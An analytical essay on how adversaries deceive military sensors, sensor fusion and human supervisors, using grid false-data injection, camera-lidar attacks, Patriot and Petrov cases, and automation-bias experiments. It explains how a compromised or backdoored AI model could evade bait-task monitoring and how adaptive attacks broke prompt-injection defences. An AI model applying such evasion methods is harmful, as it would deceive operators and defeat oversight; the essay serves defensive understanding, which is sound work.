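Suppose the garrison measures how far along the strait two ships are, and a patrol boat measures the gap between them. A freighter is at 10 km and the landing ship is at 14 km, so the gap is 4 km. If the enemy adds 6 km to the landing ship's position alone, the readings become 10, 20 and 4, and no pair of positions fits all three. The best fit puts the ships at 12 and 18 km, which leaves every reading 2 km off, enough to trigger an alarm set at 1 km. But if the enemy also adds 6 km to the gap, the readings are 10, 20 and 10, which fit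 perfectly.

He could introduce an error without changing the residual by altering any two of these three readings, but never by altering only one. For example, he could alter both positions but not the gap, which would shift both ships' apparent positions 6 km along the strait in the same direction. Liu and colleagues prove that with m readings and n unknowns, an attacker who controls any m − n + 1 readings can always introduce some error without changing the residual. Here that is 3 − 2 + 1 = 2 readings.

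An attacker often needs to falsify far fewer sources if he can choose them. In simulations of a standard test grid with 1,122 meters, falsifying ten was usually enough to put a chosen error into one chosen variable. At the weakest point of the test grids, falsifying four was enough to cause some undetected error. An attacker who gained control of meters at random needed 30 to 70 per cent of them for a reasonable chance of success. So few are needed at the weak points because most meters measure something elsewhere in the grid.

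The case of the four meters shows that having many meters guarantees little. If changing four readings can shift the estimate undetected, the state is not observable without those four meters. The 2s condition therefore fails for two false sensors, and the guarantee covers at most one false meter out of 1,122. A battlespace picture probably has similar weak points, because at any moment most of a force's sensors are not observing a given location.

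The attacker has to know H and alter the readings before the software uses them. Liu and colleagues call these strong requirements, since power companies keep their configurations secret. But they note that a commercial mapping product showed every power plant, major substation and high-voltage line in North America, and that satellite photographs or deceived employees could supply more. The attacker does not need to know how much weight the software gives each meter, because the shift is c whatever the weights are.

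The study used a simplified, linear model of a grid, and a ship's track is harder to falsify. Suppose a ship is 10 km directly offshore from a coastal radar. Shifting its reported position 6 km along the strait adds about 1.7 km to its distance from the radar. If the ship were already 20 km along the strait, the same shift would add 5.5 km. The attacker therefore has to know where the ship really is and recalculate as it moves, as the Texas researchers had to do with their drone.

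### Three reports from one feed

So far an enemy has had to falsify each source separately. He can avoid this if several sources depend on the same thing.

Suppose the garrison starts with a 1 per cent belief that an enemy fleet is at sea, or odds of 1 to 99. Three reports arrive, each 20 times more likely if the fleet is there. If the reports are independent, Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by 20 three times:

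1/99 × 20 × 20 × 20 = 80.8, or a probability of 98.8 per cent

If all three merely repeat one feed, they count once:

1/99 × 20 = 0.20, or 16.8 per cent

Software that wrongly treats the three sources as independent will display a probability of 98.8 per cent when the evidence supports 16.8 per cent. If the garrison had set its missiles to wake at 90 per cent, the enemy could wake them by falsifying one feed.

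Sources that seem independent may share an input, and this can be hard to find. Two websites may have copied the same article. A coastal radar and a patrol boat may both take their time and position from satellite navigation. Engineers call it a common-mode failure when one cause makes many systems fail at the same time, and they look for such causes when they design aircraft and power stations. An enemy can look for them too, and will deliberately exploit the one that does the most damage.

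Sources that share no equipment can still be wrong for the same reason if the enemy stages the scene itself. Suppose a fleet is present on 100 of 10,000 days and always produces the full set of reports. Suppose also that on any day without a fleet, there is a 1 per cent chance that the enemy has staged one convincingly. The enemy then stages a fleet on 99 of the 9,900 days without one. The garrison therefore sees the full set of reports on 199 days, and the fleet is real on 100 of them, or about 50 per cent.

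More sources do not raise that figure if the staging reaches them. A sixth radar or a sixtieth satellite would show the same false fleet. In general,

highest possible odds = starting odds / chance of staging when nothing is there

Belief could rise no higher than 91 per cent if the chance of staging were 1 in 1,000, and no higher than 9 per cent if it were 1 in 10. Nobody can measure this chance in advance for a real enemy, and it is likely to be highest for the events that the enemy most wants the garrison to believe in. A fusion program that reports 99.99 per cent confidence in effect relies on the assumption that staging almost never happens.

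The most valuable extra source is one the enemy cannot falsify, even if it is not very good. If the enemy didn't know about a fisherman, and his report is 20 times more likely when the fleet is real than when it is staged, the report raises belief that the fleet is real from 50 to 95 per cent.

A similar limit applies to reassuring reports. Suppose the chance of an attack is 1 per cent and the enemy could hide one attack in ten from every source at once. If no source reports an attack, the chance falls to about 0.1 per cent, and further quiet reports don't lower it if the same concealment covers them. The commander may accept that risk, but it is much higher than software would calculate if it treated each quiet source as independent evidence.

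### How many votes?

The number of sources an enemy must falsify also depends on the rule that combines them. Suppose three sensors watch the strait, and each reports either a ship or nothing.

| The system reports a ship when | Sensors to falsify to create a ship | Sensors to falsify to hide one |
|---|---|---|
| Any one sensor reports it | 1 | 3 |
| At least two report it | 2 | 2 |
| All three report it | 3 | 1 |

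No rule for combining sensor reports makes it hard both to create a false ship and to hide a real one. A force that fears missing an attack will prefer to accept any ship that at least one sensor reports, but that rule also makes the force easiest to provoke. Under it, each new sensor gives an adversary another way to create a false ship.

RAND's study of adversarial attacks analysed sensor fusion but did not test a fused system. Zhang and colleagues argue that a printed patch might fool a camera but would not fool imaging radar or software that analyses intercepted radio. They expect deception to be much harder for an enemy without access to the network, who would have to deceive all three by different physical means. But they warn that a majority vote, the simplest rule for combining the results, may be inadequate in practice because a case that confuses one sensor may also confuse the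 others.

Zhang and colleagues give the example of the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018. The car had cameras, radar and a laser scanner. The woman was pushing a bicycle across the road at night, away from a crossing. In the last 5.6 seconds, the software reclassified her at least six times. Each change erased the record of where she had been, so the software couldn't determine that she was walking into the car's path. The camera did not detect her until two seconds before the impact. According to Zhang and colleagues, two of the three sensor systems failed to identify her correctly.

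Combining sensors helps less when they all struggle with the same cases, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose three sensors each miss 10 per cent of ships and the system takes a majority vote. If their misses are independent, the vote misses 2.8 per cent of ships. If they all fail on the same hard cases, it misses 10 per cent, the same as one sensor.

The crash is an imperfect test of voting because nobody was trying to deceive the car, and its software seems to have trusted whichever sensor had just detected something instead of combining them. It better shows why a system should remember what it has already detected. Zhang and colleagues recommend that a system keep a running model of the objects around it and match every new detection to that model, even when the label changes. Uber later changed its software to keep an object's earlier positions, and American accident investigators reported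 that the new version would have avoided the collision.

A system's memory makes deception harder, because a false ship that appears in mid-strait has no history. But memory can also help the deceiver. If a landing ship has been identified as a freighter for six hours, a system that gives weight to history may need more evidence to change that label than it would for a new contact.

### What happened when researchers attacked fused sensors

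Most experiments on fusion concern self-driving cars, which commonly combine cameras with lidar, a scanner that measures distance with laser pulses. Developers had assumed that an attacker could not deceive both at once. Cao, Wang and colleagues (2021) tried to do so with a single object in *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR*.

A sticker changes an object's colour, which hardly affects lidar. A laser aimed at the lidar can create false points, but nobody had shown that it would also fool the camera's software, and using a separate trick for each sensor would have required precise timing. Cao and colleagues changed the object's shape instead, because shape affects both sensors. They started with a computer model of an ordinary object, such as a traffic cone, and moved points on its surface, calculating each time how the result would appear to the camera and the lidar. The finished cone looked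 slightly worn or broken.

The tests covered three types of altered object, each in 100 scenes recorded on real roads. The objects escaped detection by the fusion software of two open-source driving systems, Baidu's Apollo and Autoware, more than 91 per cent of the time. In a driving simulator, a car running Apollo hit the altered cone in all 100 runs and never hit a normal one.

The physical tests were smaller. The team 3D-printed the object and drove a car with a lidar past it, and the lidar software missed it in 107 of 108 frames. They tested camera and lidar together only in a miniature set-up, where both missed the object in 85 to 90 per cent of 20 positions. The team had full knowledge of the fusion software, but an object designed for one fusion program still worked against another about 75 per cent of the time. This suggests that keeping the software secret would protect a system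 only partly.

Camera and lidar have different electronics, but both observe an object's surface, so Cao and colleagues could affect both with a single change to that surface. This matters for the theory because counting sensors would have overstated the car's protection. The radar in a car's emergency brake might have detected the cone, though Cao and colleagues cite a study in which such brakes failed to prevent 60 per cent of crashes.

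Other researchers have since added radar. *SoK* (Khan, Islam and Hasan, 2026), a review of 48 studies of attacks on car sensors, describes work by Zhu and others with objects that interfere with camera, lidar and radar at the same time. Such attacks use metal foil, among other materials.

Attackers can sometimes leave one of the fused sensors alone. The review also describes "frustum attacks", by Hallyburton and others, which falsify only the lidar data but keep it consistent with the camera's. A frustum is the wedge of space that a camera's view of an object covers. A single camera measures direction well but distance poorly, so false laser points anywhere in the wedge behind a real car can agree with the picture. The same weakness lets a radar repeater place a false aircraft farther along the radar's line of sight. The attack also illustrates the 2s condition, because the car under attack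 has two sensors but only one good measurement of distance.

Fused positioning has a related weakness. Khan and colleagues include a 2020 study in which Shen and others attacked it through satellite navigation alone. The usual software for combining positions, a Kalman filter, gives each source a weight that falls with the square of its expected error. Suppose satellite navigation and a second source each have an expected error of 1 metre. They get equal weight, so a false shift of 10 metres in the satellite position moves the combined position by 5 metres. If the second source's expected error grows to 10 metres, perhaps because the car has nothing nearby to measure against, the system relies almost entirely on satellite navigation, which gets 99 per cent of the weight, and the same false shift moves the combined position by 9.9 metres.

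Designers can limit how far any single source can move the combined position. But the same limit slows genuine corrections, so the system takes longer to detect that the vehicle has drifted.

Of the 48 studies Khan and colleagues reviewed, 41 altered the raw input to sensors and only six attacked the fusion stage. Most evaluations used recorded data or simulation. Many papers on single-sensor attacks recommended fusion as the remedy without showing that it would have stopped the attack. The reviewers also simulated their own attack, which combined an infrared laser aimed at the camera with false lidar points to create an object that wasn't there. They say this proves the threat is practical, but a digital simulation cannot show that because it leaves out the problem of keeping two beams on the sensors of a moving car.

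The experiments show that fusion can fail, but not how often it would fail in a war. All the sensors on a car look at the same scene from nearly the same place within a fraction of a second, so one misshapen cone could deceive several of them. The garrison's sources are kilometres apart, some don't look at the ship at all, and their reports arrive over hours. A misshapen object would not make the neighbour's radio traffic sound like ordinary trade. But the longer gaps between reports also allow more innocent explanations for a contradiction. If the radar shows a ship where this morning's satellite image showed open water, the ship may simply have moved.

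### Asking a question the enemy hasn't prepared for

All the checks so far compare data after they arrive. A force can also do something unpredictable and see whether the data reflect it. The control researchers Yilin Mo and Bruno Sinopoli proposed this as a defence against replay attacks, like the one in which Stuxnet played back recorded data to hide its sabotage from the operators at Natanz.

The operator of a plant adds small random changes to the commands that he sends to the machines. In a live plant, each change produces a small ripple in the readings a moment later. A recording contains only the ripples of old commands. The ripple can be much smaller than the normal noise, because software can average over many readings. If it compares n readings with the test signal, then

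error of the average = noise / √n

Suppose the ripple is a fifth as large as the noise. After 400 readings, the error is a twentieth of the noise, or a quarter of the ripple, so the software can fairly reliably tell whether the ripple is there. At one reading a second, this takes just under seven minutes. Halving the ripple disturbs the plant less but raises the time to about 27 minutes.

The check fails if the attacker can see the test signal and calculate the response. Stuxnet's makers could probably have done both, so a useful test at Natanz would have needed a separate device that sent the signal and measured the response with its own sensor. The method also can't detect false data that were generated rather than recorded, if whoever produces them can react to the test signal in time.

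The garrison also cannot send commands to somebody else's ship, but it can vary its own radar pulses at random and check that the echoes follow the same pattern. Recorded echoes would fail this test, but a repeater or a metal reflector on a raft would pass because both return the new pulse. An intruder could avoid the test by inserting finished tracks after the radar's computer has processed the echoes, unless the software kept the raw echoes and compared them with the tracks.

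The garrison can also order a satellite picture at short notice, or radio the supposed freighter and ask it to turn. An empty raft would not turn, and an adversary who had invented a ship in AIS data would have to fake the turn on radar as well. But a landing ship broadcasting a freighter's identity could simply turn. The turn would show the garrison that a crewed ship was there, but not what it carried.

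Commanders can test their own staff and software in a similar way. *DASH* (Wan, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) simulated a surveillance team of ground robots, an AI model and a human analyst, any of which an enemy might have taken over. The command centre mixed "bait tasks" with known answers into the team's work. It planted objects for the robots to find, gave the model test prompts and showed the analyst images that the centre had already identified. Wrong answers lowered the centre's trust in a team member. If that trust fell below a certain level, the centre reinstalled the robot's software, retrained the model or replaced the analyst.

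The team with bait tasks still completed most of its missions under frequent attack. The success rate is given as about 80 per cent in the paper's abstract but 60 per cent in its introduction, so the size of the benefit is uncertain. The simulation also assumed that nobody could tamper with the command centre, which would be the best target for an intruder who wanted to control the whole picture.

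Bait works best against someone who falsifies often. Suppose one task in 20 is bait, and a compromised analyst who can't tell which tasks are bait falsifies one in ten. On average, he will complete 200 tasks and falsify 20 of them before he falsifies a bait task. If his only aim is to misreport one landing ship, he can answer everything else correctly and will probably never be caught. A classifier with a backdoor would also pass, unless a bait image happened to contain the trigger.

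## Would the people supervising the system notice?

Bait tasks would probably not expose an analyst or a program that misreports a single ship. The garrison then depends on the officer at the console, who has to approve the launch. If he sees only the system's own display, he is not an independent check, because false data that deceived the software will deceive him too. Governments often present such officers as the safeguard against machine error, and some require human judgement over the use of force.

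Suppose the system warns of an incoming missile and the officer has no other information. He is fairly cautious and approves 80 per cent of launches. A false warning looks exactly like a real one on his screen, so he approves 80 per cent of those too. By Bayes' rule,

odds that the missile is real, after his approval = odds before × 0.80 / 0.80

The supervisor's approval doesn't make a warning any more likely to be real, because his caution reduces launches against real and false missiles by the same proportion. If he could telephone a radar operator on another hill, and still approved 80 per cent of launches against real missiles but only 10 per cent against false ones, his approval would multiply the odds that a warning was real by eight.

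Calling another radar site helps only if that radar collects its own data. The officer also needs time to call, authority to hold fire afterwards, and enough knowledge of the system's faults to think of calling. In 2003, two American missile crews lacked most of these things.

### One minute over Kuwait

Early on 23 March 2003, in the first days of the invasion of Iraq, a British Tornado bomber began its descent towards an air base in Kuwait. A US Army Patriot battery, which could shoot down missiles and aircraft, was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles. A symbol on its screen indicated an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, flying straight at the battery. The crew fired, and the Patriot missile killed the Tornado's pilot and navigator.

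Patriot's computers show operators their conclusions as icons, according to MIT Technology Review. The crew therefore saw the label "missile" rather than the evidence for it. According to the Ministry of Defence's summary of the RAF's inquiry, *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the software reached that label by comparing the track with criteria based on the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide. These criteria were broad enough to fit a bomber coming in to land. The inquiry concluded that narrower criteria, based on what Iraq was known to have, would have been better.

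The crew had one apparent check, identification friend or foe (IFF). This radio system sends a challenge to an aircraft, which replies with a code. The Tornado did not reply. The inquiry concluded that its IFF had a fault, most likely a power failure that gave no warning in the cockpit. The coalition also used a simpler, unencrypted code, but the battery had not loaded it.

The software used the lack of a reply as one of its criteria for a hostile missile, and the inquiry found that a reply would have prevented the classification. The missing reply must have looked to the crew like a second piece of evidence that the track was hostile, but it was not independent of the classification, because both resulted from the same broken device.

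The battery's communications equipment was also still on the way from the United States, so the crew reached their headquarters by radio through a neighbouring battery. The inquiry thought a fuller picture of the airspace would have made the crew more likely to recognise the Tornado as friendly.

The crew had about one minute to decide. According to the Ministry of Defence, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed if they had waited, but a real missile might have killed them first. They had been taught to fire early and trust the system, and had spent little training time on false alarms. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports US Central Command's finding that they had followed existing procedures and fired in perceived self-defence. They presumably had authority to hold fire, but nothing they could see gave them a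 reason to do so.

### Nine missiles among 41,000 flights

The following month, Patriot missiles killed the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18 fighter. This time the software had classified the aircraft as a ballistic missile. Central Command found that operators at two batteries and a command centre had all made the same mistake, according to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004). Crews with similar software and training can easily make the same error, so agreement among them doesn't show that they are right.

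Some crews may also have seen missiles where there was nothing. In *Patriot = H.A.L.?* (2004), Robert Riggs, a television reporter who accompanied a Patriot battery, says operators saw incoming ballistic missiles that sometimes did not exist and at other times were American aircraft. Official findings support only the claim about aircraft. The public summary of the report by the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, says the system misclassified real aircraft but does not mention phantom tracks. The full report is classified. Both fatal shootings involved real aircraft, so they are evidence of false labels rather than false tracks.

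The Defense Science Board considered the operating method a poor match for the war. A largely automatic system with trusting operators would suit a heavy missile attack, but in Iraq Patriot engaged nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. The two fatal mistakes amounted to about one per 20,000 sorties. But *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) counts only 11 engagements by American Patriot units, so the mistakes made up 18 per cent of those engagements.

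A slightly worse classifier would have made most warnings false. If the software had labelled one flight in 1,000 as a missile, the crews would have seen 41 false missiles and nine real ones:

41 / (41 + 9) = 82 per cent false

Flights are only a rough unit, because some aircraft never came near a battery and others passed several. Still, an officer who knows how rarely the enemy fires has information that the symbol on his screen doesn't show.

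The crews could also have known more about the software's faults. Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, led a study of the shootings at the request of Major General Michael Vane, who was worried about operators' "absolute trust in automation". Hawley found that earlier tests had revealed misclassification problems, which developers had not fully corrected and the crews' training never covered. The Army's own inquiry criticised training that relied on "rote drills". According to an Army briefing described in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), twelve years of concentrating on ballistic missiles had also weakened operators' ability to keep track of other aircraft.

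Hawley warns against putting too much blame on the operators, who largely did what the Army had trained them to do. In *Machine Failing*, Ding (2024) likewise connects the Patriot shootings and other military accidents to how armed forces buy and develop software. One of his cases is the 2017 collision between the destroyer USS *John McCain* and an oil tanker, which killed ten sailors. The US Navy first blamed the crew, but later investigations found problems with the ship's navigation software.

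After the shootings, the Defense Science Board recommended giving Patriot operators more control. That alone would have done little to help the crew in Kuwait, who would still have seen the same symbol and received no reply. The board also called for better identification equipment and better links between air-defence systems, which could have given the crew other information to check against the screen. But these links can also spread a false track, so they need care when deception is likely. If a neighbouring battery is displaying a track it received from the first battery, telephoning it does not provide independent confirmation.

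### What Petrov knew that his screen did not show

Twenty years before the Patriot shootings, a Soviet officer refused to believe a missile warning. Just after midnight on 26 September 1983, the Oko satellite system reported that the United States had launched a nuclear missile, and it soon reported four more. The moment was especially dangerous, Paul Scharre explains in *Army of None*, because Soviet forces had shot down a Korean airliner three weeks earlier, killing 269 people, and the country was on alert for retaliation.

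Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, reported a malfunction to his superiors. In interviews after the Soviet Union collapsed, he said that he expected a real American attack to involve far more than five missiles, that as an engineer he knew Oko was new and did not fully trust it, and that Soviet ground radars had not confirmed the launch. Sunlight reflected from high clouds had apparently registered on the satellites as the heat of missile engines.

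The ground radars were Petrov's only independent sensor, but they could not detect a missile still below the horizon, so they would have shown nothing in the first minutes of a real attack either. In those minutes he relied mostly on his knowledge of Oko and his ideas about American strategy. He later said he had never been certain.

Petrov's doubt about Oko would have helped against almost any false alarm, but his expectation that a real attack would involve many missiles helped only because this false alarm showed just five. An enemy who wanted to provoke a Soviet launch would have simulated hundreds, and one who knew how Soviet officers reasoned might have begun a real attack with five. Petrov's case shows how much an expert can contribute, but people remember it because he was right. In 2023, Israeli officers wrongly dismissed Hamas's battle plan because of their own expectations about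 the enemy.

He also had more time than the Patriot crew, since a missile from the United States takes about half an hour to arrive. The Soviet Union could wait several minutes and still be able to respond. The officials who stopped the boarding of the Chinese ship in 2026 also had time to ask where the report had come from.

### When the other sources have a reason to agree

Besides its Oko satellites, the Soviet Union had a system called VRYAN, which used signs of an American attack that agents looked for abroad, such as the stockpiling of blood. The agents had no connection to Oko's sensors, so they should have been a good check on the satellites, but they filled VRYAN with bogus reports because the KGB rewarded quantity.

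Suppose an honest agent always reports a warning sign when there is one and mistakenly reports one 5 per cent of the time when there isn't. His report is 20 times more likely if the sign is real. Another agent, who has to fill a quota, invents a sign 80 per cent of the time when he finds none. His report is only 1 / 0.8 = 1.25 times more likely if the sign is real. Ten such reports, even if the agents invent them independently, multiply the odds by

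1.25¹⁰ = 9.3

Ten padded reports are therefore weaker evidence than one honest report. Software that treated all ten agents as honest would multiply the odds of an attack by 20 ten times, and would put the probability at almost 100 percent even though nobody was planning one.

An adversary could exploit such a system without bribing or impersonating anyone. He would only need to give the agents something ambiguous to report, such as a public blood drive, because they already have an incentive to treat it as a threat. A modern force could create the same problem if it judged analysts, or the AI agents that help them, by how many threats they find. To judge whether a source is independent, a supervisor therefore has to know what the people behind it gain from reporting a threat, as well as where they got their data.

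### What happens when people can check the machine

The Patriot crew had almost no independent evidence to check the display against. Experiments on automation bias test whether people use such evidence when they have it. The largest in a national-security setting is Horowitz and Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), a survey experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin repeated it in *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people from the original survey who were aged 25 or under and had attended university.

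Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or an enemy. They judged by the taper of its wings and the shape of its wing tips and tail. After five practice rounds, they saw ten partly hidden aircraft for seven or ten seconds each. They gave an answer, received advice from an AI or a human analyst in most rounds, and could then keep or change their answer. The researchers chose at random whether the advice was correct and whether participants read that the adviser had been tested extensively or was still being tested.

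The main results cover the easier rounds with AI advice, in which participants could check the aircraft's features for themselves.

| Result | West Point cadets | Matched public |
|---|---|---|
| Followed wrong advice, as a share of all these rounds | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Followed wrong advice when they received it, as estimated by the researchers' model | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Did not follow correct advice, as a share of all these rounds | 44.4% | 45.1% |

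The second row is the more useful measure of automation bias because it counts only rounds in which the AI was wrong. In those rounds, the AI misled cadets about one time in 12 and the public nearly one time in five. Kahn and colleagues suggest that West Point's training may explain the difference, but they did not test this. The cadets were also better at the task. They identified 77 per cent of the practice aircraft correctly, while the public managed 52 per cent, barely better than chance, and people who are guessing have good reason to take advice. The difference remained after statistical adjustment for practice scores, although five practice rounds measure skill only roughly.

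The third row is doubtful evidence for Kahn and colleagues' conclusion that both groups reject good advice far more often than they accept bad advice. They say they included only rounds in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer. But 236 cadets with five easier rounds each, four-ninths of them with AI advice, would produce about 524 rounds with advice, and they count 516. They therefore appear to have included nearly every round with AI advice, including many in which a cadet had already given the right answer and had no reason to change it. How often the participants wrongly rejected good advice remains unclear.

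Cadets changed their answer in 8.5 per cent of rounds when they read that the adviser had been extensively tested, compared with 4.6 per cent when they read that it was still in testing. Whether the adviser was an AI or a person made almost no difference. Trusting a better-tested adviser is sensible in ordinary conditions, but tests on genuine data reveal little about how a system handles data that an enemy has falsified. Earlier research cited by Kahn and colleagues found that people make more automation-bias errors with a system that is consistently very accurate than with one whose accuracy varies. Deception may therefore work best against a system that has performed well for months.

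The experiment did not test omission errors, in which people fail to act because the system has raised no alarm. This is the kind of error that would help the landing ship most. Participants always had an aircraft in front of them and a question to answer, but the garrison's officer has nothing to prompt him to look for a ship on a night when his screen shows ordinary merchant traffic.

### A fabricated video at a NATO exercise

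In a NATO exercise in late 2025, experienced military planners reportedly had accurate information and ignored it. This account, in *Reality Defender Joins NATO's Cognitive Warfare Experimentation*, comes from Rauschenbach, who heads public-sector business at Reality Defender, a company that sells software for detecting deepfakes (convincing fake videos, images or voices made with AI).

Reality Defender made the fakes for the exercise. The planners received detailed, verified reports that a fictional region posed no imminent threat, along with fabricated material, including a news video. Rauschenbach says they repeatedly ignored the reports in favour of that one video and ordered military action. She concludes that armed forces urgently need automated deepfake detection, which her company sells.

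NATO has published much less. NATO Allied Command Transformation's *GLOW 2025* (2025) describes an experiment in Portugal in September 2025 on how AI affects the decisions of operators and commanders. Three companies, from France, Britain and the United States, took part, along with eight supporting experts. This may be the same trial, but the announcement does not name Reality Defender or give results. NATO Allied Command Transformation's *NATO’s Innovation Continuum 2025 Culminates in SHINE Event* (2025) and NCIA's *Innovation Continuum 2025 successfully wraps up in Türkiye* (2025) describe the programme's final event in Istanbul, but neither mentions the deepfakes. Biometric Update's *With NATO experiment, Reality Defender exposes military’s deepfake weakness* relies on Reality Defender's post.

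None of these accounts gives the number of planners or describes a control group. A fair test would give some planners the same reports without the video, to see how many ordered action anyway. It would also need enough planners to make chance an unlikely explanation for any difference. Suppose six of eight planners with the video ordered an attack, compared with three of eight without it. If the planners were randomly assigned and the video had no effect, a gap at least that large in the same direction would still occur about one time in six. The planners also faced hostile AI analysis tools, so the video may not explain the whole result.

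The exercise is therefore weak evidence of how often a fake video would work, but it illustrates a different failure from the one in Kuwait. These planners apparently had an independent source and time to read it, but under pressure they gave more weight to a vivid video. A detector might have helped by labelling the video as fake. But the planners would have had to trust the detector too, and an enemy could test videos against a commercial detector before using them.

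### The price of suspicion

Without better information, teaching people to expect deception has the same drawback as making them more cautious. If the officer at the console becomes more distrustful and approves 40 per cent of launches instead of 80, he halves his response to real missiles as well as false ones.

Distrust of a correct machine may have contributed to the loss of Iran Air Flight 655, which the American cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down in 1988, killing all 290 people on board. Kahn and colleagues say that the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, and that the crew rejected this under extreme stress. Ding instead uses the case as an example of how flaws in software development contribute to accidents. Both explanations may be partly right, since a crew can overlook correct information that a system presents badly.

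An adversary can create distrust deliberately by triggering false alarms. Suppose the garrison has no idea at first how reliable its invasion alarm is. Laplace's rule of succession, a simple way to learn from experience, estimates the chance that the next alarm is real as

(real alarms so far + 1) / (all alarms so far + 2)

Before the first alarm, the estimated chance that an alarm is real is 1/2. After nine false alarms, it is 1/11, or 9 per cent. The real fleet can then sail on the tenth night in full view of every sensor. This is much easier than creating a false world because the enemy needs access to only one source. The trick also works better if the garrison discovers that the earlier alarms were false. *The Mechanism of Cognitive Warfare* (Pîrlogeanu, 2026) makes a related argument about whole populations, in which repeated threat signals wear down people's judgement without changing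 their beliefs.

People do not always stop responding to false alarms, however. The US Department of Defense's *False Alarms and False Targets* lists 60 missile alarms from the 1991 Gulf War that did not correspond to an attack. It attributes most of them to misread heat detections from satellites, much like the error Petrov faced. Many soldiers and civilians still put on protective gear and took shelter, even though commanders often cancelled the alarms within minutes. Taking shelter causes little disruption, so it makes sense even when an attack is unlikely. Waking a whole garrison every night is far more disruptive, and firing at a ship that may be a freighter can't be undone.

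Training can also make officers suspicious of the wrong things. *Finding Deepfakes* (Brennan, Sutherlin and colleagues, 2025) describes a tabletop exercise in which participants had to deal with a flawed AI system. Reflections by students and staff suggest that the system's failures could erode trust in intelligence products. These are impressions rather than measurements, but they point to a real risk. Soviet intelligence similarly distrusted its best British spies because it had learned to expect British deception.

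The Defense Science Board wanted Patriot crews to train with confusing scenarios and "unbriefed surprises", according to its full report, which Hawley quotes. To prepare crews for deception, those surprises would have to include both true warnings that look suspicious and false ones that look convincing, so that an instructor could count both kinds of error. Without the true warnings, the instructor couldn't tell whether an officer who rejects every false warning is very good at finding evidence or simply rejects everything.

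## How far can weapons be trusted to act on inputs an enemy can falsify?

An officer who trains on both convincing false warnings and suspicious true ones gets two error rates, one for believing false warnings and one for dismissing true ones. A test of a weapon's software often gives only the share of cases it got right. That figure can be accurate and still be a poor guide to how well it will perform in a war in which the enemy chooses when the software makes mistakes.

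Suppose a classifier is right 95 per cent of the time in ordinary use but only 40 per cent of the time under deception. If the enemy deceives it in a tenth of its uses, its overall accuracy is

0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 40% = 89.5%

A fall from 95 to 89.5 per cent looks tolerable. But the enemy will save his deceptions for the night the fleet sails, and those few uses may decide the battle. If each deceived use matters 20 times as much as an ordinary one, accuracy weighted by importance is

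(90 × 95% + 10 × 20 × 40%) / (90 + 10 × 20) = 57%

An enemy may not even need to falsify the classifier's inputs. The classifier might misidentify every ship that has the low sun behind it, but no others. Testers who photograph ships at every hour could correctly report 95 per cent accuracy, while an enemy who knew about this weakness would sail only in those conditions and be misidentified every time.

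More tests of the same kind don't solve this. To be 95 per cent confident that a fault occurs in fewer than one use in 1,000, testers need about 3,000 consecutive uses without it. That calculation assumes that cases in a war will resemble those in the test, but an enemy using deception tries to make them different.

*National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), President Trump's June order on AI in the armed forces and intelligence agencies, defines reliability as performing without failure "under given conditions", and robustness as keeping up performance in varied circumstances, including ones outside the intended conditions. A test average measures reliability, but a system facing deception needs a particularly strict kind of robustness, because an enemy picks the circumstances that the system handles worst.

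### One weakness in a thousand drones

An average failure rate also doesn't show whether failures come one at a time or all together. If a force sends out 1,000 drones and each has an independent 1 per cent chance of failing, it loses about ten per mission. It will lose more than 20 in fewer than one mission in 500, so the commander can cover the losses with a few spares.

Now suppose that the drones have no independent faults but all run the same software, with one weakness that something triggers in 1 per cent of missions. The average loss is the same:

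1% of missions × 1,000 drones = 10 drones per mission

But on 99 missions out of 100 every drone works, and on the other one they all fail at once, which is called common-mode failure. Testers would notice the independent faults on the first day, when about ten drones dropped out, but 50 test missions would miss the shared weakness about 60 per cent of the time. The 1 per cent also covers only accidental triggers, and an enemy who discovers the trigger can use it on any mission he chooses.

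The force could divide the drones into five groups of 200, each with different software. A weakness in one group's software would then cost 200 drones, unless the trigger worked on other groups too. That is a real possibility, since attacks on image classifiers often carry over between models of different designs. If the trigger had a 60 per cent chance of working on each of the other four groups, the expected loss would be

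200 + 4 × 0.6 × 200 = 680 drones

Different sensors and separately collected training data should therefore help more than different suppliers alone.

The White House memorandum criticises dependence on single vendors and tells agencies to buy from several, mainly so that no company can switch off a system that troops rely on. Using several vendors would also limit common-mode failure, in which one flaw makes many systems fail at once. But the memorandum also says each technology should, where possible, be available across the armed forces and intelligence agencies for several missions, which would spread any weakness in it just as widely.

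### What testing has achieved

The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, has run two programmes on deceiving AI. One of them, GARD (Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception), concentrated on defences. According to DARPA's *GARD* page, attacks were becoming more complex, needed less and less knowledge of the target system and were holding up well against countermeasures.

GARD's clearest public achievement is a common way to test defences. Its test bed, Armory, lets researchers run a defence against known attacks and change the scenario to see whether the result holds (DARPA, 2021). Armory draws on a software library that covers altered inputs, poisoned training data, model theft and attempts to extract information from a model. In March 2024 DARPA gave defensive tools from the programme to the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office, according to DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology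 to shield military AI systems from trickery* (2024).

Testing against known attacks can expose a bad defence, but a defence that passes may only stop attacks its designers have seen. Two of the language-model defences that Nasr and colleagues broke in *The Attacker Moves Second* were meant to stop instructions hidden in documents. The attackers' success rate was as low as 1 per cent with the fixed attacks in a standard benchmark, but above 95 per cent against both defences when an automated search adjusted each attempt to the defence.

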